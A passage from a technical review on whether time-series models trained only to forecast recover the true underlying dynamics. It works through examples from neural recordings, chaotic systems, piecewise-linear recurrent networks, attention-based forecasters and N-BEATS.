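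To forecast one of the five series, a model has 50 inputs. Two have a coefficient of 0.5 and the other 48 are irrelevant. As before, there are 100 observations, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the noise has variance 1, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Moving every estimate 0.3 toward zero would remove nearly all the irrelevant inputs, but it would also shrink the real coefficients to about 0.2, which adds about 0.20 to the expected squared error. The best forecasts come from moving the estimates by only about 0.15, which lowers the added error to about 0.09 but leaves about six irrelevant inputs in the model. Shmueli lists shrinkage methods of this kind as very useful for prediction but not for explanation.

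### A long plateau of equally good models

In these linear examples, the mistakes involve small coefficients. More flexible models can predict almost equally well but give different accounts of how the system works. Genkin and Engel (2020) demonstrated this in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, using simulated recordings of neurons.

In their simulations a latent state x moves along a line, like a ball on a hilly track that someone keeps shaking. The height of the track is the potential Φ(x), and the state obeys

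dx/dt = −D·Φ′(x) + √(2D)·ξ(t)

where Φ′ is the slope of the track, ξ is random noise and D sets the strength of the noise. The ball tends to settle in valleys. A potential with one valley describes a system that fluctuates around a single resting state, and a potential with two describes a system that switches between two states. The researcher sees only the times at which a neuron fires, which are random but more frequent for some values of x than for others.

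Genkin and Engel supplied D and the relation between x and the firing rate, and let Φ be any continuous curve. They then adjusted Φ step by step to make the training spikes more probable. Like DCIts, the model has a form people can read and a training loss with no explanation term. It is therefore a good test of whether training for prediction recovers the true dynamics, since the fitted Φ can be plotted over the true one.

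neuralflow's *Example 2*, part of the documentation for their software, reproduces one of the experiments. The true potential had two valleys. There were two samples of about 20,000 spikes each. Half of each sample served for training and half for validation, and training ran for 50,000 steps.

At some point in training, the curve closely matched the true potential. After that, it developed extra bumps and dips that fitted chance features of the sample. The score on the validation spikes improved quickly and then stayed almost level for a long time, so it gave little sign of this overfitting, which researchers usually expect to detect when predictions for new data get worse. Along this plateau, models with different curves predicted almost equally well. The overfitted models even generated spike trains with nearly the same averages and correlations as those of the true model.

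Chance determined which model on the plateau had the best validation score. Genkin and Engel repeated the simulation with new training and validation data from the same potential. In some repeats the best-scoring model closely matched the truth, and in others it had false features. The validation spikes are a random sample too, so a false model can score best on them by luck. Common forms of regularisation, which penalise or limit complexity, did not solve the problem. Larger samples made selecting a false model less likely, but the probability remained substantial with realistic amounts of data.

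A validation set may be too small to show which of two models forecasts better. Suppose the researcher estimates the regression coefficient at 0.15 when its true value is 0.05, an error of one standard error. Including the input then raises the expected squared error by 0.0075. On 100 validation observations, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.03, so the model with the input still has the lower measured error about 40 per cent of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the expected difference would take about 6,400 observations.

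Researchers in genomics have met the same problem with deep networks. According to *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, performance on new data is a poor guide to which networks give reliable maps of the nucleotides that matter.

However, Genkin and Engel's procedure reliably recovered the true potential when they gave it unlimited data by drawing a new set of spikes at every training step. This is good evidence that the false features came from fitting the same limited sample repeatedly, rather than from training for prediction itself.

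### Choosing models that agree across samples

Few experimenters can draw new data at every step, so Genkin and Engel proposed another way to choose a model. They fit the model separately to two samples and look for the point at which the results stop agreeing, because true features should appear in every sample while features that fit noise should differ between samples.

Genkin and Engel compare curves of equal complexity rather than curves after the same number of training steps, because a feature can appear early in one sample and late in another. They define complexity as the negative entropy of the latent trajectories. It is low for a flat potential, where the state can move anywhere, and rises when valleys and barriers restrict where the state goes.

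In the simulations, curves from different samples overlapped closely until their complexity exceeded roughly that of the true potential, then diverged. The curves at this boundary closely matched the true potential. Researchers must still choose how much disagreement between curves to allow. The example in neuralflow uses a threshold of 0.01 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the same example, a threshold of 0.03 selects more complex curves that no longer agree.

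Genkin and Engel then applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys performing a fixation task. Neurons there alternate between vigorous and faint firing. Earlier researchers had fitted one model with abrupt switches between two states and another with smooth fluctuations. They could use either model to divide a recording into "on" and "off" periods, so neither fit showed whether the underlying potential has one valley or several.

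Genkin and Engel split the data in half and fitted each half separately. The models with the best validation scores had potentials with inconsistent shapes, while the models chosen for agreement between the halves had potentials with two valleys. Recordings from other channels gave similar curves. The neurons switch largely in step, so the curves should be similar if they reflect brain activity and not noise. The result favours switching between two states, although nobody knows the true potential in a real brain.

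Checking for agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that affects every sample in the same way. Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2020), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, produced several errors that would probably affect every sample in the same way. They simulated decisions in which the latent state starts near the middle of its range and the trial ends when the state first reaches one of two boundaries. The true potential was a straight slope. A model that included the starting position and the stopping rule recovered this slope from 200 trials.

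They then removed the requirement that the state be at a boundary when the trial ends. The fitted potential developed a large barrier near one boundary, and the data were more probable under this false potential than under the true one. More trials would not remove such a barrier, because it compensates for a false assumption, not for noise. This supports Barić and Horvatić's worry about imposed structure, though the fix, a correct assumption about how trials end, was also imposed structure.

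In later work, the group checked the method against an intervention. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, studied monkeys deciding which colour dominated a checkerboard. Neuroscientists had argued for years over whether neural activity ramps up gradually or jumps during a single decision, as Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) describes. In this framework, gradual ramping corresponds to a potential with a straight slope, and jumping to one with two barriers. The fitted potentials had a nearly straight slope towards the correct choice and a single barrier on the way to the wrong one, so they matched neither account.

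The fits converged for 117 of 128 neurons in one monkey and 67 of 88 in the other, and the shapes were very similar across neurons. Genkin and colleagues also found the method accurate on simulated data and on an experiment in which researchers established the true dynamics independently by perturbing neurons with light. The perturbation provides evidence that agreement among neurons could not, because it doesn't depend on the assumptions shared by all the fits.

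### Extra dynamics that good predictions conceal

A fitted model can also contain the true dynamics and add others that do not exist. Dabholkar and Barak (2025) studied this in *When predict can also explain* using co-smoothing, a standard test for models of neural recordings. The model infers a latent state from some of the neurons and uses it to predict the activity of the rest. This is not strictly forecasting, because the model sees the first group's activity over the whole trial. But researchers use the co-smoothing score as they use forecast error, as a substitute for comparing the inferred latent state with the true one, which they can't observe.

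To compare models against known dynamics, Dabholkar and Barak used one model, the teacher, to generate data for others, the students. In one test, the teacher was a recurrent network trained to remember two bits, and they trained 30 students, with between 3 and 64 latent variables, on its simulated spikes. The better a student predicted the held-out neurons, the more accurately they could reconstruct the teacher's latent state from the student's. But they could reconstruct the student's latent state from the teacher's for only some of the students that predicted well. The others had a lot of activity unrelated to the teacher's.

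Hidden Markov models show how good predictions can come from the wrong dynamics. A hidden Markov model jumps between a fixed set of hidden states, and its output depends only on the current state. The teacher cycled through four states. One student had ten states but stayed almost entirely within the same cycle. Another had eight states, including the four in the cycle, but it often started outside the cycle and sometimes left it. Its extra states produced the same outputs as states in the cycle, so they didn't make its predictions less accurate.

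Penalizing extra parameters would not have helped here. If the two students fitted equally well, AIC and BIC would both select the one with eight states, which had fewer parameters but was further from the truth. Dabholkar and Barak's reason for looking beyond these criteria is instead that models with far more parameters than they seem to need now often predict very well.

The proposed alternative, few-shot co-smoothing, freezes the part of the model that infers the latent state and trains a new readout from that state to the neurons, using only k trials. Unnecessary states make the readout harder to learn because the same few observations have to cover more states.

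An earlier version of the paper by Dabholkar and Barak gives a simple example in which a neuron fires with the same probability at each of two time steps. One student model uses the same state for both steps, so with k trials it can estimate the probability from 2k observations. Another uses a separate state for each step and has to estimate the probability twice, from k observations each time. The expected loss in log-likelihood is about 1/(2k) for the first student and 1/k for the second. With five trials the losses are 0.1 and 0.2. With 500 trials they are 0.001 and 0.002, so the extra state barely affects the result of a test that trains the readout on many trials.

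The criterion worked well in simulations. Among the recurrent student models whose ordinary scores were nearly as good as the teacher's, those that scored higher with two trials tended to have fewer extra dynamics. The earlier version found the same pattern among 400 hidden Markov student models, using six trials.

Dabholkar and Barak also trained transformers on four sets of recordings from monkeys. They had no teacher for these recordings, so they tried to reconstruct each model's latent state from the latent states of all the others. If every good predictor contains the true state and each adds different extras, the model with the fewest extras should be the easiest to reconstruct. Few-shot scores tracked how easily a model could be reconstructed, while ordinary scores mostly did not. On a task in which monkeys reached around barriers, two models had ordinary scores of 0.341 and 0.342,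 but their few-shot scores were 0.292 and 0.012 when the readout was trained on 64 trials.

Real recordings provide weaker evidence than simulations, because a false feature that all the models share would be easy to reconstruct and would go unnoticed. Few-shot scores are also hard to compare between models with different kinds of readout, since some readouts may be easier to learn from a few trials.

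Few-shot co-smoothing is a prediction score with no term that rewards a readable explanation. This partly supports the case for prediction, because it shows that a predictive test can favour the truer model if it penalises unnecessary structure. But Dabholkar and Barak used the score to choose among trained models, not to train them.

### Large simulated datasets and small real ones

The case for training on forecast error alone is strongest when data are plentiful. Someone with a simulator can generate new series at every training step, so the model can't overfit to a fixed sample. With that much data, including weak causes also improves the forecasts. Training for prediction then has a good chance of finding the true dynamics, if they are identifiable and the model can represent them.

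Even unlimited data would not rule out extra dynamics that leave the predictions unchanged. The eight-state student would predict just as well on any number of new trials. Genkin and Engel avoided much of this ambiguity by supplying the relation between the latent state and the firing rate, which fixed their model's coordinates. Their success with fresh data therefore doesn't show that a network that learns its own latent state would also recover the true dynamics.

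A method's success on a large simulated benchmark is weak evidence that it will recover the true dynamics from a short laboratory or hospital recording. When data are scarce, the model that forecasts best may leave out causes that are real but weak, and a model with almost the same score may imply quite different dynamics. It is safer to keep every model whose validation error is within sampling noise of the best, and to interpret only the features that recur across fits to separate parts of the data.

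The drawback is that each part contains fewer observations. In the regression with 100 observations, a real cause is better left out if its size is below 0.1, and dividing the data in half raises that threshold to about 0.14. Features that recur in both halves are more likely to be real, but a weak cause may exist even if it appears in neither.

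## Training a flexible forecaster and reading its dynamics

Genkin and Engel could plot their fitted model over the true one because they restricted it to a potential on a line. A researcher who wants to assume less can train a general-purpose network to predict the series and then analyse the network as a dynamical system. This is the closest to pure prediction of all the ways to recover dynamics. The individual weights mean little, so the researcher computes properties of the whole network, such as the states where it comes to rest, whether nearby states return to them, and the long-run statistics of its trajectories. As with delay embedding, the number and stability of the resting states can match those of the real process even when the network's latent variables look nothing like the real ones.

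Most of this work uses one of three kinds of network. A recurrent network computes the next latent state from the present one. A common version is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose gates control how much of the old state carries over. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) uses a network to compute the state's rate of change, and a numerical solver adds up the changes. A piecewise-linear recurrent network updates the state with a rule made of linear pieces, which makes it the easiest of the three to analyse.

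### Finding fixed points in a piecewise-linear network

Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Why a Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling*, describe a piecewise-linear design with very few bends, the almost-linear recurrent network:

z(t) = A·z(t−1) + W·Φ(z(t−1)) + h

Here z is a list of M latent variables, A and W are matrices of weights, and h is a list of constants. The function Φ replaces negative values with zero for P of the variables and leaves the others unchanged.

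One latent variable is enough to show the method. With A = 2, W = −4 and h = 0.5, the network is

z(t) = 2·z(t−1) − 4·max(0, z(t−1)) + 0.5

The analysis then goes as follows.

1. Split the range into regions where the rule is a straight line. For z ≤ 0 the next state is 2z + 0.5, and for z > 0 it is −2z + 0.5.
2. Find the fixed points, where the next state equals the present one. Solving z = 2z + 0.5 gives −0.5, and solving z = −2z + 0.5 gives 1/6. Each lies in the region whose line produced it, so both are genuine.
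3. Check their stability. The slopes are 2 and −2. Both exceed 1 in size, so a small displacement from either point doubles at each step, and both points are unstable.
4. Look for cycles by chaining the lines. A step in the negative region followed by one in the positive region takes z to −4z − 0.5, which equals z at −0.1. The network therefore has a cycle between −0.1 and 0.3. Its slope over two steps is −4, so it is unstable too.
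5. Compute the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the slope's size along a trajectory. Here it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Trajectories that start between −0.5 and 0.5 stay there, and a positive exponent in a bounded region means chaos.
6. Run the network for thousands of steps, discard the early ones and record how often it visits each part of its range. This network spreads its time evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. (On a computer it needs a little added noise, because each step uses up one of the finite number of binary digits.)

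With more latent variables, each slope becomes a matrix. For a given region, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every variable that Φ leaves unchanged and a 0 for every variable it sets to zero. The rule in that region is z(t) = (A + WD)·z(t−1) + h, and the only possible fixed point is (I − A − WD)⁻¹h, if the inverse exists. The fixed point is genuine if it lies in that region, and stable if every eigenvalue of A + WD is smaller than 1 in absolute value. To get the Lyapunov exponents, one multiplies the matrices A + WD along a long trajectory, takes the logarithms of the factors by which the product stretches different directions, and divides by the number of steps.

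A piecewise-linear network has 2^P regions, where P is the number of nonlinear latent variables. With 20 latent variables, it has 8 regions if only three are nonlinear, but more than a million if all of them are. A GRU or a neural ODE has no such set of regions to list, so researchers search numerically for states where the change is close to zero and compute the eigenvalues there.

### Accurate predictions from superfluous dynamics

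These calculations describe the network correctly. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath, 2022) tested whether they also describe the process that generated the data, by comparing GRUs and neural ODEs on simulated recordings of neurons. The simulation converted the trajectory of the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic system with three variables, into the firing rates of ten neurons and drew random spikes at those rates.

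They cut the recording into 1,600 segments of 70 time steps and trained the models on four fifths of them. In each model, an encoder read the spikes of a whole segment and estimated the latent state at its start. The learned rule then ran from that state for 70 steps without further data, and training made the observed spikes as probable as possible. Everything after the starting state therefore has to come from the learned dynamics, although, as with co-smoothing, this isn't strictly forecasting.

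A neural ODE with three latent variables predicted the firing rates accurately, while a GRU needed ten to do as well. To measure how much of a model's activity was spurious, Sedler and colleagues introduced state R², the share of the variance in the model's latent state that a linear function of the true state explains. The three-variable neural ODE scored 0.94. The best GRU, which had 50 variables, scored 0.69, so a linear function of the true state could not explain about a third of its activity.

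The fixed points differed in the same way. Those of the three-variable neural ODE closely matched the true ones in stability and oscillation. Those of the larger GRUs had many extra attracting directions, so a trajectory could start far outside the true attractor and still be drawn in. Anyone who analysed such a GRU would find strong convergence that the process doesn't have.

All the models, including the neural ODEs, struggled with the central fixed point of the Lorenz system, which few trajectories approach, and missed a fixed point of the Rössler system that lay far from the data. On the Lorenz data, neural ODEs with five or ten latent variables predicted spikes noticeably better than those with the correct three, so selecting by validation error would have given the wrong dimension. Sedler and colleagues suspect this is due to chaos, because small errors in the estimated starting state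 grow and extra variables may help the model correct them later.

In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to the readout, the function that turns the latent state into firing rates. A readout is injective if different latent states always give different rates. Without this property, a model can use latent variables that improve its predictions but don't correspond to anything in the recording. When models had ten latent variables and a linear readout, about six of the ten dimensions had no effect on the predicted rates. Yet the models predicted best when they had more than three latent variables, the number in the true system.

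Their model, ODIN, combines a neural ODE with an approximately injective nonlinear readout. They tested it on Arneodo data in which each neuron responded to the latent state through a different S-shaped curve. With three latent variables, state R² was 0.70 for models with a linear readout, 0.89 for those with an ordinary nonlinear readout, and 0.93 for ODIN. When the models had more latent variables than the true system, R² fell rapidly for the ordinary nonlinear readout but stayed high for ODIN. This matters because nobody knows the true number of latent variables behind a real recording.

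On recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, ODIN scored 0.333 on co-smoothing with ten latent variables, while a linear-readout model with 25 scored 0.287. A recurrent model with 100 variables scored higher than both. Because the true dynamics are unknown, these scores can't show whether the larger model captured real activity or produced more spurious activity.

*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) addresses another ambiguity, this one about a system's external inputs. The toolkit, first released in 2025 as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, contains simulated recordings from networks trained on five tasks, such as storing three bits or moving an arm. It scores models on how well they reproduce the neural activity, how little spurious latent activity they add, and how accurately they infer the inputs.

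The last criterion is needed because a model can reproduce the activity with the wrong dynamics. For example, suppose a system stores the sign of the latest input pulse. A brief pulse pushes it into one of two stable states, where it stays until a pulse of the opposite sign arrives. A model that has to infer the inputs could instead infer a long input that holds the state in place, and have no stable states of its own. It would predict the same spikes and follow the same latent trajectory, with a perfect state R², but the memory would be in its inputs, not its dynamics.

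Versteeg, McCart and colleagues also warn that models with invented features often reproduce activity better than models without them, but they cite the ODIN experiments, so this isn't independent confirmation. Still, a good prediction score is weak evidence of correct dynamics when the latent dimension, the readout and the inputs are all unconstrained.

### Small errors at every step, wrong behaviour in the long run

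Even without extra latent variables, a model can be given every variable, make tiny errors and still behave quite differently from the process over long times.

Suppose the one-variable network analysed above is the true process, and a trained model copies it exactly except within 0.001 of the fixed point 1/6, where it always outputs 1/6. The model's one-step error never exceeds 0.002. Its root mean square error over a long true trajectory is about 0.00005, which would pass almost any forecasting test.

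A true trajectory that enters this narrow window soon leaves, because its distance from 1/6 doubles at each step, but the model's trajectory never leaves. The model's trajectory has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering at each step, so after a few thousand steps it is almost certainly a flat line, while the true process still moves over its whole range.

The error is much easier to see in the slope than in the forecast. Inside the window, the true slope is −2 and the model's is 0. The root mean square error of the slope is about 0.09, more than 1,700 times that of the forecast.

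Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system to predict the state 0.01 time units ahead. One such model had an average relative error below 5 per cent in the rate of change at 8,000 test points, but its long trajectories had the wrong shape. They then trained the same architectures with a second term in the loss:

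‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖² + λ‖dF̂(x) − dF(x)‖²

F gives the true next state and F̂ gives the model's. The matrices dF and dF̂ contain their derivatives, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The table compares the two losses on the Wasserstein distance between long-run distributions and on the combined error in the three Lyapunov exponents. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.

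| Architecture | Distance, forecast error alone | Distance, with derivatives | Exponent error, forecast error alone | Exponent error, with derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.012 |
| Residual network | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.011 |
| Fourier layers | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.051 |

The models trained only on forecast error reproduced the positive exponent (about 0.9) reasonably well, but not the negative one (about −14.5), which measures how fast trajectories return to the attractor. One likely reason is that the Lorenz attractor is almost a flat sheet, so the data contain little information about what happens to a state displaced from it. This can't be the full explanation, though, because adding data from outside the attractor didn't correct the long-run statistics.

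In a fluid-like system with 127 variables, the best model trained with derivatives estimated more than half of the first 64 exponents to within 10 per cent of their true values, compared with two for the best model trained without derivatives.

Few experiments isolate the effect of the loss so well, since each architecture is trained with and without the extra term. The results are evidence against training on one-step error alone. They don't favour training for interpretability, though, because the extra term adds information about the process (its true derivatives) without rewarding a readable model. Researchers have these derivatives when they simulate known equations, but Durstewitz and colleagues point out that the derivatives are extremely hard to estimate from real recordings.

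Even correct derivatives don't guarantee correct statistics. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, Park and colleagues prove that if a model's values and derivatives stay close to the true ones along the model's own trajectory, some true trajectory stays close to the model's. But that true trajectory may be very unusual. In the example above, the flat line at 1/6 is a true trajectory, yet almost no starting state leads to it. Their theorem therefore also assumes that the matching trajectory is typical. On a tent-shaped map with small repeated kinks in its sides, a network trained with derivatives reproduced the map reasonably well but had the wrong Lyapunov exponent.

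### Horizon, teacher forcing and input noise

A researcher who lacks the true derivatives can train the model on longer forecasts, where errors in the slope become errors in the forecast. For a trajectory that starts at the edge of the flawed model's window, the forecast is off by 0.002 after one step and by 0.256 after eight.

Training a model to forecast a chaotic system over long horizons is difficult because training relies on the gradient, which measures how the error responds to each weight. Over several steps, the gradient contains the product of the derivatives at each step, and the same product defines the Lyapunov exponents. If the model is chaotic, as it must be to reproduce a chaotic process, this product grows exponentially. In the one-variable example, it doubles at every step and exceeds a million after 20 steps. Durstewitz and colleagues cite a proof by Mikhaeil and colleagues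 that this growth is unavoidable.

Teacher forcing limits the growth by feeding observed data back into the model during training. If the data replace the model's state at every step, the model trains only on one-step errors and never has to cope with its own mistakes. Two milder versions are common in work on dynamics:

- Sparse teacher forcing lets the model run freely for a fixed interval and then resets its state to the data. A rule of thumb sets the interval to ln 2 divided by the largest Lyapunov exponent, the time in which a small error doubles. For the Lorenz system this is about 0.77 time units, or 77 steps of 0.01. For the one-variable example it is a single step, so the rule is more useful for finely sampled systems.
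- Generalised teacher forcing mixes the two at every step, using (1 − α) times the model's state plus α times the state inferred from the data. This multiplies each derivative in the product by 1 − α. In the one-variable example, α = 0.5 reduces the growth factor from 2 to 1 and so keeps the gradient from growing.

Both methods train on forecast error and do not reward the model for being readable. They change how forecasts are made during training, and the reset interval or the value of α affects which dynamics the model learns.

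Another option is to add random noise to the model's inputs while leaving the targets unchanged, so that the model learns to recover from small errors. A linear rule shows the side effect. Suppose the true rule multiplies x by a, the values of x have variance s², and the added noise has variance σ². The coefficient that minimises the squared error is then

a·s² / (s² + σ²)

If s is 1 and σ is 0.1, the coefficient is 1 per cent too small, and if σ is 0.5 it is 20 per cent too small. In a direction where the data hardly vary, s is close to zero and so is the coefficient, whatever a is. The model then pulls stray states straight back towards the data. This keeps long forecasts from diverging, but the speed of the return depends on the added noise rather than the process, so a stability analysis of the model would partly measure the noise level chosen for training.

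Researchers can also put long-run statistics into the loss. According to Durstewitz and colleagues, Platt and colleagues significantly improved the long-term forecasts of one type of recurrent network by including a single Lyapunov exponent. Poggi, Martens and colleagues (2026), in *Equation free data-driven modelling of chaotic processes*, argue that no stable procedure can recover the parameters of a chaotic system, because a tiny change in one parameter may turn chaos into a regular cycle. They use a statistical model instead of an equation, and argue that such a model is stable at a suitable scale.

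### Long-run statistics on real data

Durstewitz and colleagues argue that the whole field of forecasting should adopt these training methods. They compared three models designed to reconstruct dynamics with three ordinary forecasters on eight real datasets, training each model separately on each dataset. They measured short-term error relative to a naive forecast. To assess long-term behavior, they generated 10,000 steps from each model and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the states it visited with those in the data.

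The two measures disagreed most clearly on recordings of human brain activity from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Short-term error | Long-run mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA (linear autoregression) | 2.59 | 10.48 |
| N-BEATS | 2.87 | 8.15 |
| PatchTST (a transformer) | 3.60 | 6.08 |
| Reservoir computer (fixed random network, trained output) | 4.20 | 0.24 |
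| Shallow piecewise-linear network | 4.88 | 0.26 |
| Almost-linear recurrent network | 5.38 | 0.27 |

The three ordinary forecasters had the lowest short-term errors and by far the largest long-run mismatches. The contrast was less extreme on other datasets, but the model with the lowest short-term error also had the smallest long-run mismatch on only three of the eight datasets.

The long-run measure can also mislead. Many forecasters predict an average over possible futures, and this average can settle to a constant even if the model's equation is exactly right. For example, the true rule for the series with lags 3 and 7 settles to a constant when it runs without its noise. A flat long-run forecast is therefore a clear fault only if the process would keep moving without random disturbances. If noise drives the process, a deterministic chaotic model may match the long-run statistics by generating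 from its own equation the irregular movement that noise causes in the real process.

A model can also reproduce the distribution of states well but get an exponent wrong. This happened when Park and colleagues fitted a model with random latent dynamics to the Lorenz system, which has no noise. The model's negative Lyapunov exponent was about −11.8 instead of −14.5. Matching the long-run distribution is thus a harder test than one-step error, but it doesn't show that the model has found the governing equation.

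Foundation models raise the question of whether one network can learn dynamics in general. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) trained DynaMix with sparse teacher forcing on about 600,000 simulated trajectories from 34 cyclic or chaotic systems. Given a sample of a new series, it forecasts that series without further training. DynaMix combines the predictions of several almost-linear networks, using another network to weight them according to the current state and the sample.

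Durstewitz and colleagues compared DynaMix with four other foundation models on the same eight datasets. DynaMix had the smallest long-run mismatch on seven of them, but the lowest short-term error on only two. DynaMix has about 10,000 parameters, while Chronos, a transformer trained on a large collection of real and artificial series, has roughly 100 million. Given part of a chaotic series, Chronos tends to repeat a pattern from it, so its forecast becomes a cycle.

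The result isn't due to the training data alone. Panda, another transformer, was trained on simulations of 20,000 dynamical systems, yet its long-run mismatch was larger than DynaMix's on all eight datasets. Durstewitz and colleagues think the training method may matter far more than the architecture. Their comparison can't settle this, because DynaMix differs from Panda in both method and architecture, and because they helped develop several of the models that did well. A better test would be to train Panda's architecture with sparse teacher forcing, or DynaMix's without it.

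DynaMix is also harder to analyse than its parts. Another nonlinear network sets the weights on its component networks according to the state, so the combined rule is not piecewise linear and the fixed-point formula no longer applies. Its good long-run statistics show that a small network can imitate many systems, but they don't provide a readable account of any of them.

### Looser constraints and better ones

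Some of these results support Barić and Horvatić's suspicion of imposed structure. The linear readout in the ODIN experiments was a false assumption about how neurons respond that distorted the dynamics. An ordinary nonlinear network in its place recovered the latent state better. The GRU has a similar weakness because it can represent a more complicated rule only by adding latent variables, which introduce superfluous dynamics.

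But more freedom was only part of what helped. Sedler and colleagues removed parts of their neural ODE one at a time. Replacing its multilayer network with a simpler one made the predicted rates much less accurate, which favours flexibility. Removing the connection that adds each change to the previous state reduced accuracy about as much. That connection constrains the model by building in the assumption that each state stays close to the one before it. Running the model in continuous time, the feature that gives neural ODEs their name, made little difference.

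ODIN's advantage at higher dimensions also came from a constraint. Versteeg and colleagues got similar results when they replaced its readout with a different injective network, which suggests that injectivity was responsible. *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics* (2026) reports that stronger forecasters handle the step from past to future more directly, and that improving this step can make forecasts more accurate.

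These constraints concern how a state can change, how it relates to the measurements, and how errors build up over time. None of them specifies the terms of the governing equation or rewards a model for being readable. The evidence therefore supports training without an explanation term, but not the claim that a low forecast error is enough to reveal the true dynamics.

A researcher with real data must choose the number of latent variables, the training horizon and the amount of forcing without knowing which values are right, so it helps to refit the model with several values of each. A fixed point that appears at only one setting, or that lies far from any observed trajectory, is more likely to come from the training than from the process.

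## Forecasters built to explain themselves and how the built-in structure can mislead

Researchers have to compute a forecaster's fixed points and Lyapunov exponents after training. Other forecasters produce an explanation with every forecast, such as weights on past values, separate curves for trend and season, named concepts, a short list of selected inputs or an energy function. If the process doesn't fit the form the designer chose, the explanation can be wrong even when the forecasts are good.

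### Attention weights

An attention layer computes a score e for each item in a list, such as the input series or the past time steps, and turns the scores into weights:

α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network multiplies what it has computed for each item by that item's weight and adds the results. Users generally take a large weight to mean that the forecast depends strongly on that item.

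Readers can't tell from an attention weight whether an item raises or lowers the forecast. If the true rule is half the last value of one series minus half the last value of another, attention can at best give both series a weight of 0.5. Ozyegen, Wang and Cevik (2023) make this criticism of the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a well-known attention-based forecaster, in *DANLIP*. Their own model multiplies each attention weight by a second learned factor, which can be negative.

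Attention weights also apply to the network's intermediate results, not to the raw data. In a recurrent network, the result for the latest time step already contains information from earlier steps. A large weight on that step therefore doesn't show that the latest value matters.

*Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions* (Barić, Fumić and colleagues, 2021) tested four attention-based networks on simulated series with known rules. (Barić and co-author Horvatić later designed DCIts.) Each simulation had about 20,000 time steps, and the networks predicted from the previous ten, which covered every lag in the rules. One simulation used the five separate series with lags 3 and 7. In another, two series each depended only on the other's past.

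| Network | Mean squared error, five separate series | Sources, five separate series | Sources, two series driving each other | Lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-RNN | 0.0015 | Cannot show a series acting on itself | Has only one weight, which is always 1 | Weights cannot be traced to input lags |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.0018 | Correct | Correct, with low confidence | Biased towards the end of the window |
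| seq2graph | 0.011 | Almost equal weights for all series | Wrong: favours the first series | Biased towards the start of the window |
| TCDF | 0.02 | Correct when it reports a link | Wrong: one series drives both | Almost always wrong |

Only IMV-LSTM found the right sources in both problems. It keeps a separate memory for each input series, so a weight on one memory refers to a single series. But each memory mixes time steps, which probably explains why IMV-LSTM got the lags wrong. The weights seq2graph gave to the five separate series contained no usable information about the sources. They were between 0.18 and 0.22, where equal weights would be 0.2, and varied by about 0.05 between runs.

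Forecast error was a poor guide to which explanations were right. TCDF had the highest error on the five separate series but never reported a false source. For one of those series, however, it found a link in only one run out of ten. DA-RNN had the lowest error but could not represent the true answer.

A harder problem had four series. Two depended only on their own past. The other two copied one of those two, and an earlier value of the first series determined which one. IMV-LSTM and TCDF both identified the two self-driven series but wrongly indicated that the copying series also depended on their own past.

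The networks could also give wrong weights on very easy data. Barić and colleagues gave IMV-LSTM three series based on the logistic map, a simple rule that produces anything from a constant to chaos depending on a number r. With r = 1.5, the series settled to a constant, and the forecast error was almost zero, but the weights were completely wrong. With r = 3.55, the series cycled through several values and the weights improved. With r = 3.56996, at the edge of chaos, the weights were right for the two series that followed the map but wrong for the third, which was an average of past values of the other two.

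They conclude that learning the true process helps a network more when the problem is complex. The failure on the switching series doesn't fit this well. A better explanation for the logistic map result is that a constant series contains no information about its sources. Results from a grid of interacting magnetic spins support this explanation. IMV-LSTM's weights identified each spin's true neighbours, but less clearly at low temperatures, where the spins rarely changed and copying the last state was usually enough to predict the next one.

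All four networks are trained only to reduce forecast error. Their mistakes are therefore evidence against the idea that training for prediction is enough to produce a true explanation, and also against using attention to display one.

### Trend and seasonal curves

N-BEATS (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) gives its explanation as curves. The model is a chain of blocks. Each block produces part of the forecast and a reconstruction of the part of its input it has accounted for. The network subtracts this reconstruction from the block's input and passes the rest to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of the partial forecasts.

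In the interpretable version, the first group of blocks can produce only a polynomial of low degree and the second group only a sum of waves:

trend(t) = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t² + …

season(t) = Σ [ aᵢ cos(2πit) + bᵢ sin(2πit) ]

Here t runs from 0 to just under 1 over the forecast horizon. Ordinary neural networks inside the blocks compute the coefficients from recent values.

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. On the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, the interpretable and unrestricted versions both had an average percentage error of 11.17%. On a set of tourism series, the error was 18.97% for the interpretable version and 18.47% for the unrestricted one.

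The evidence for the explanation is much weaker. Oreshkin and colleagues plotted the two curves for six series, one for each sampling frequency from yearly to hourly. The trend curves were smooth and the seasonal curves were cyclical, while each half of the unrestricted network produced a mixture of the two. But a low-degree polynomial is smooth whatever the data, and nobody knows the true trend of these series. The plots therefore show that the restriction works as designed, but they don't show that the processes consist of a trend and a seasonal cycle.

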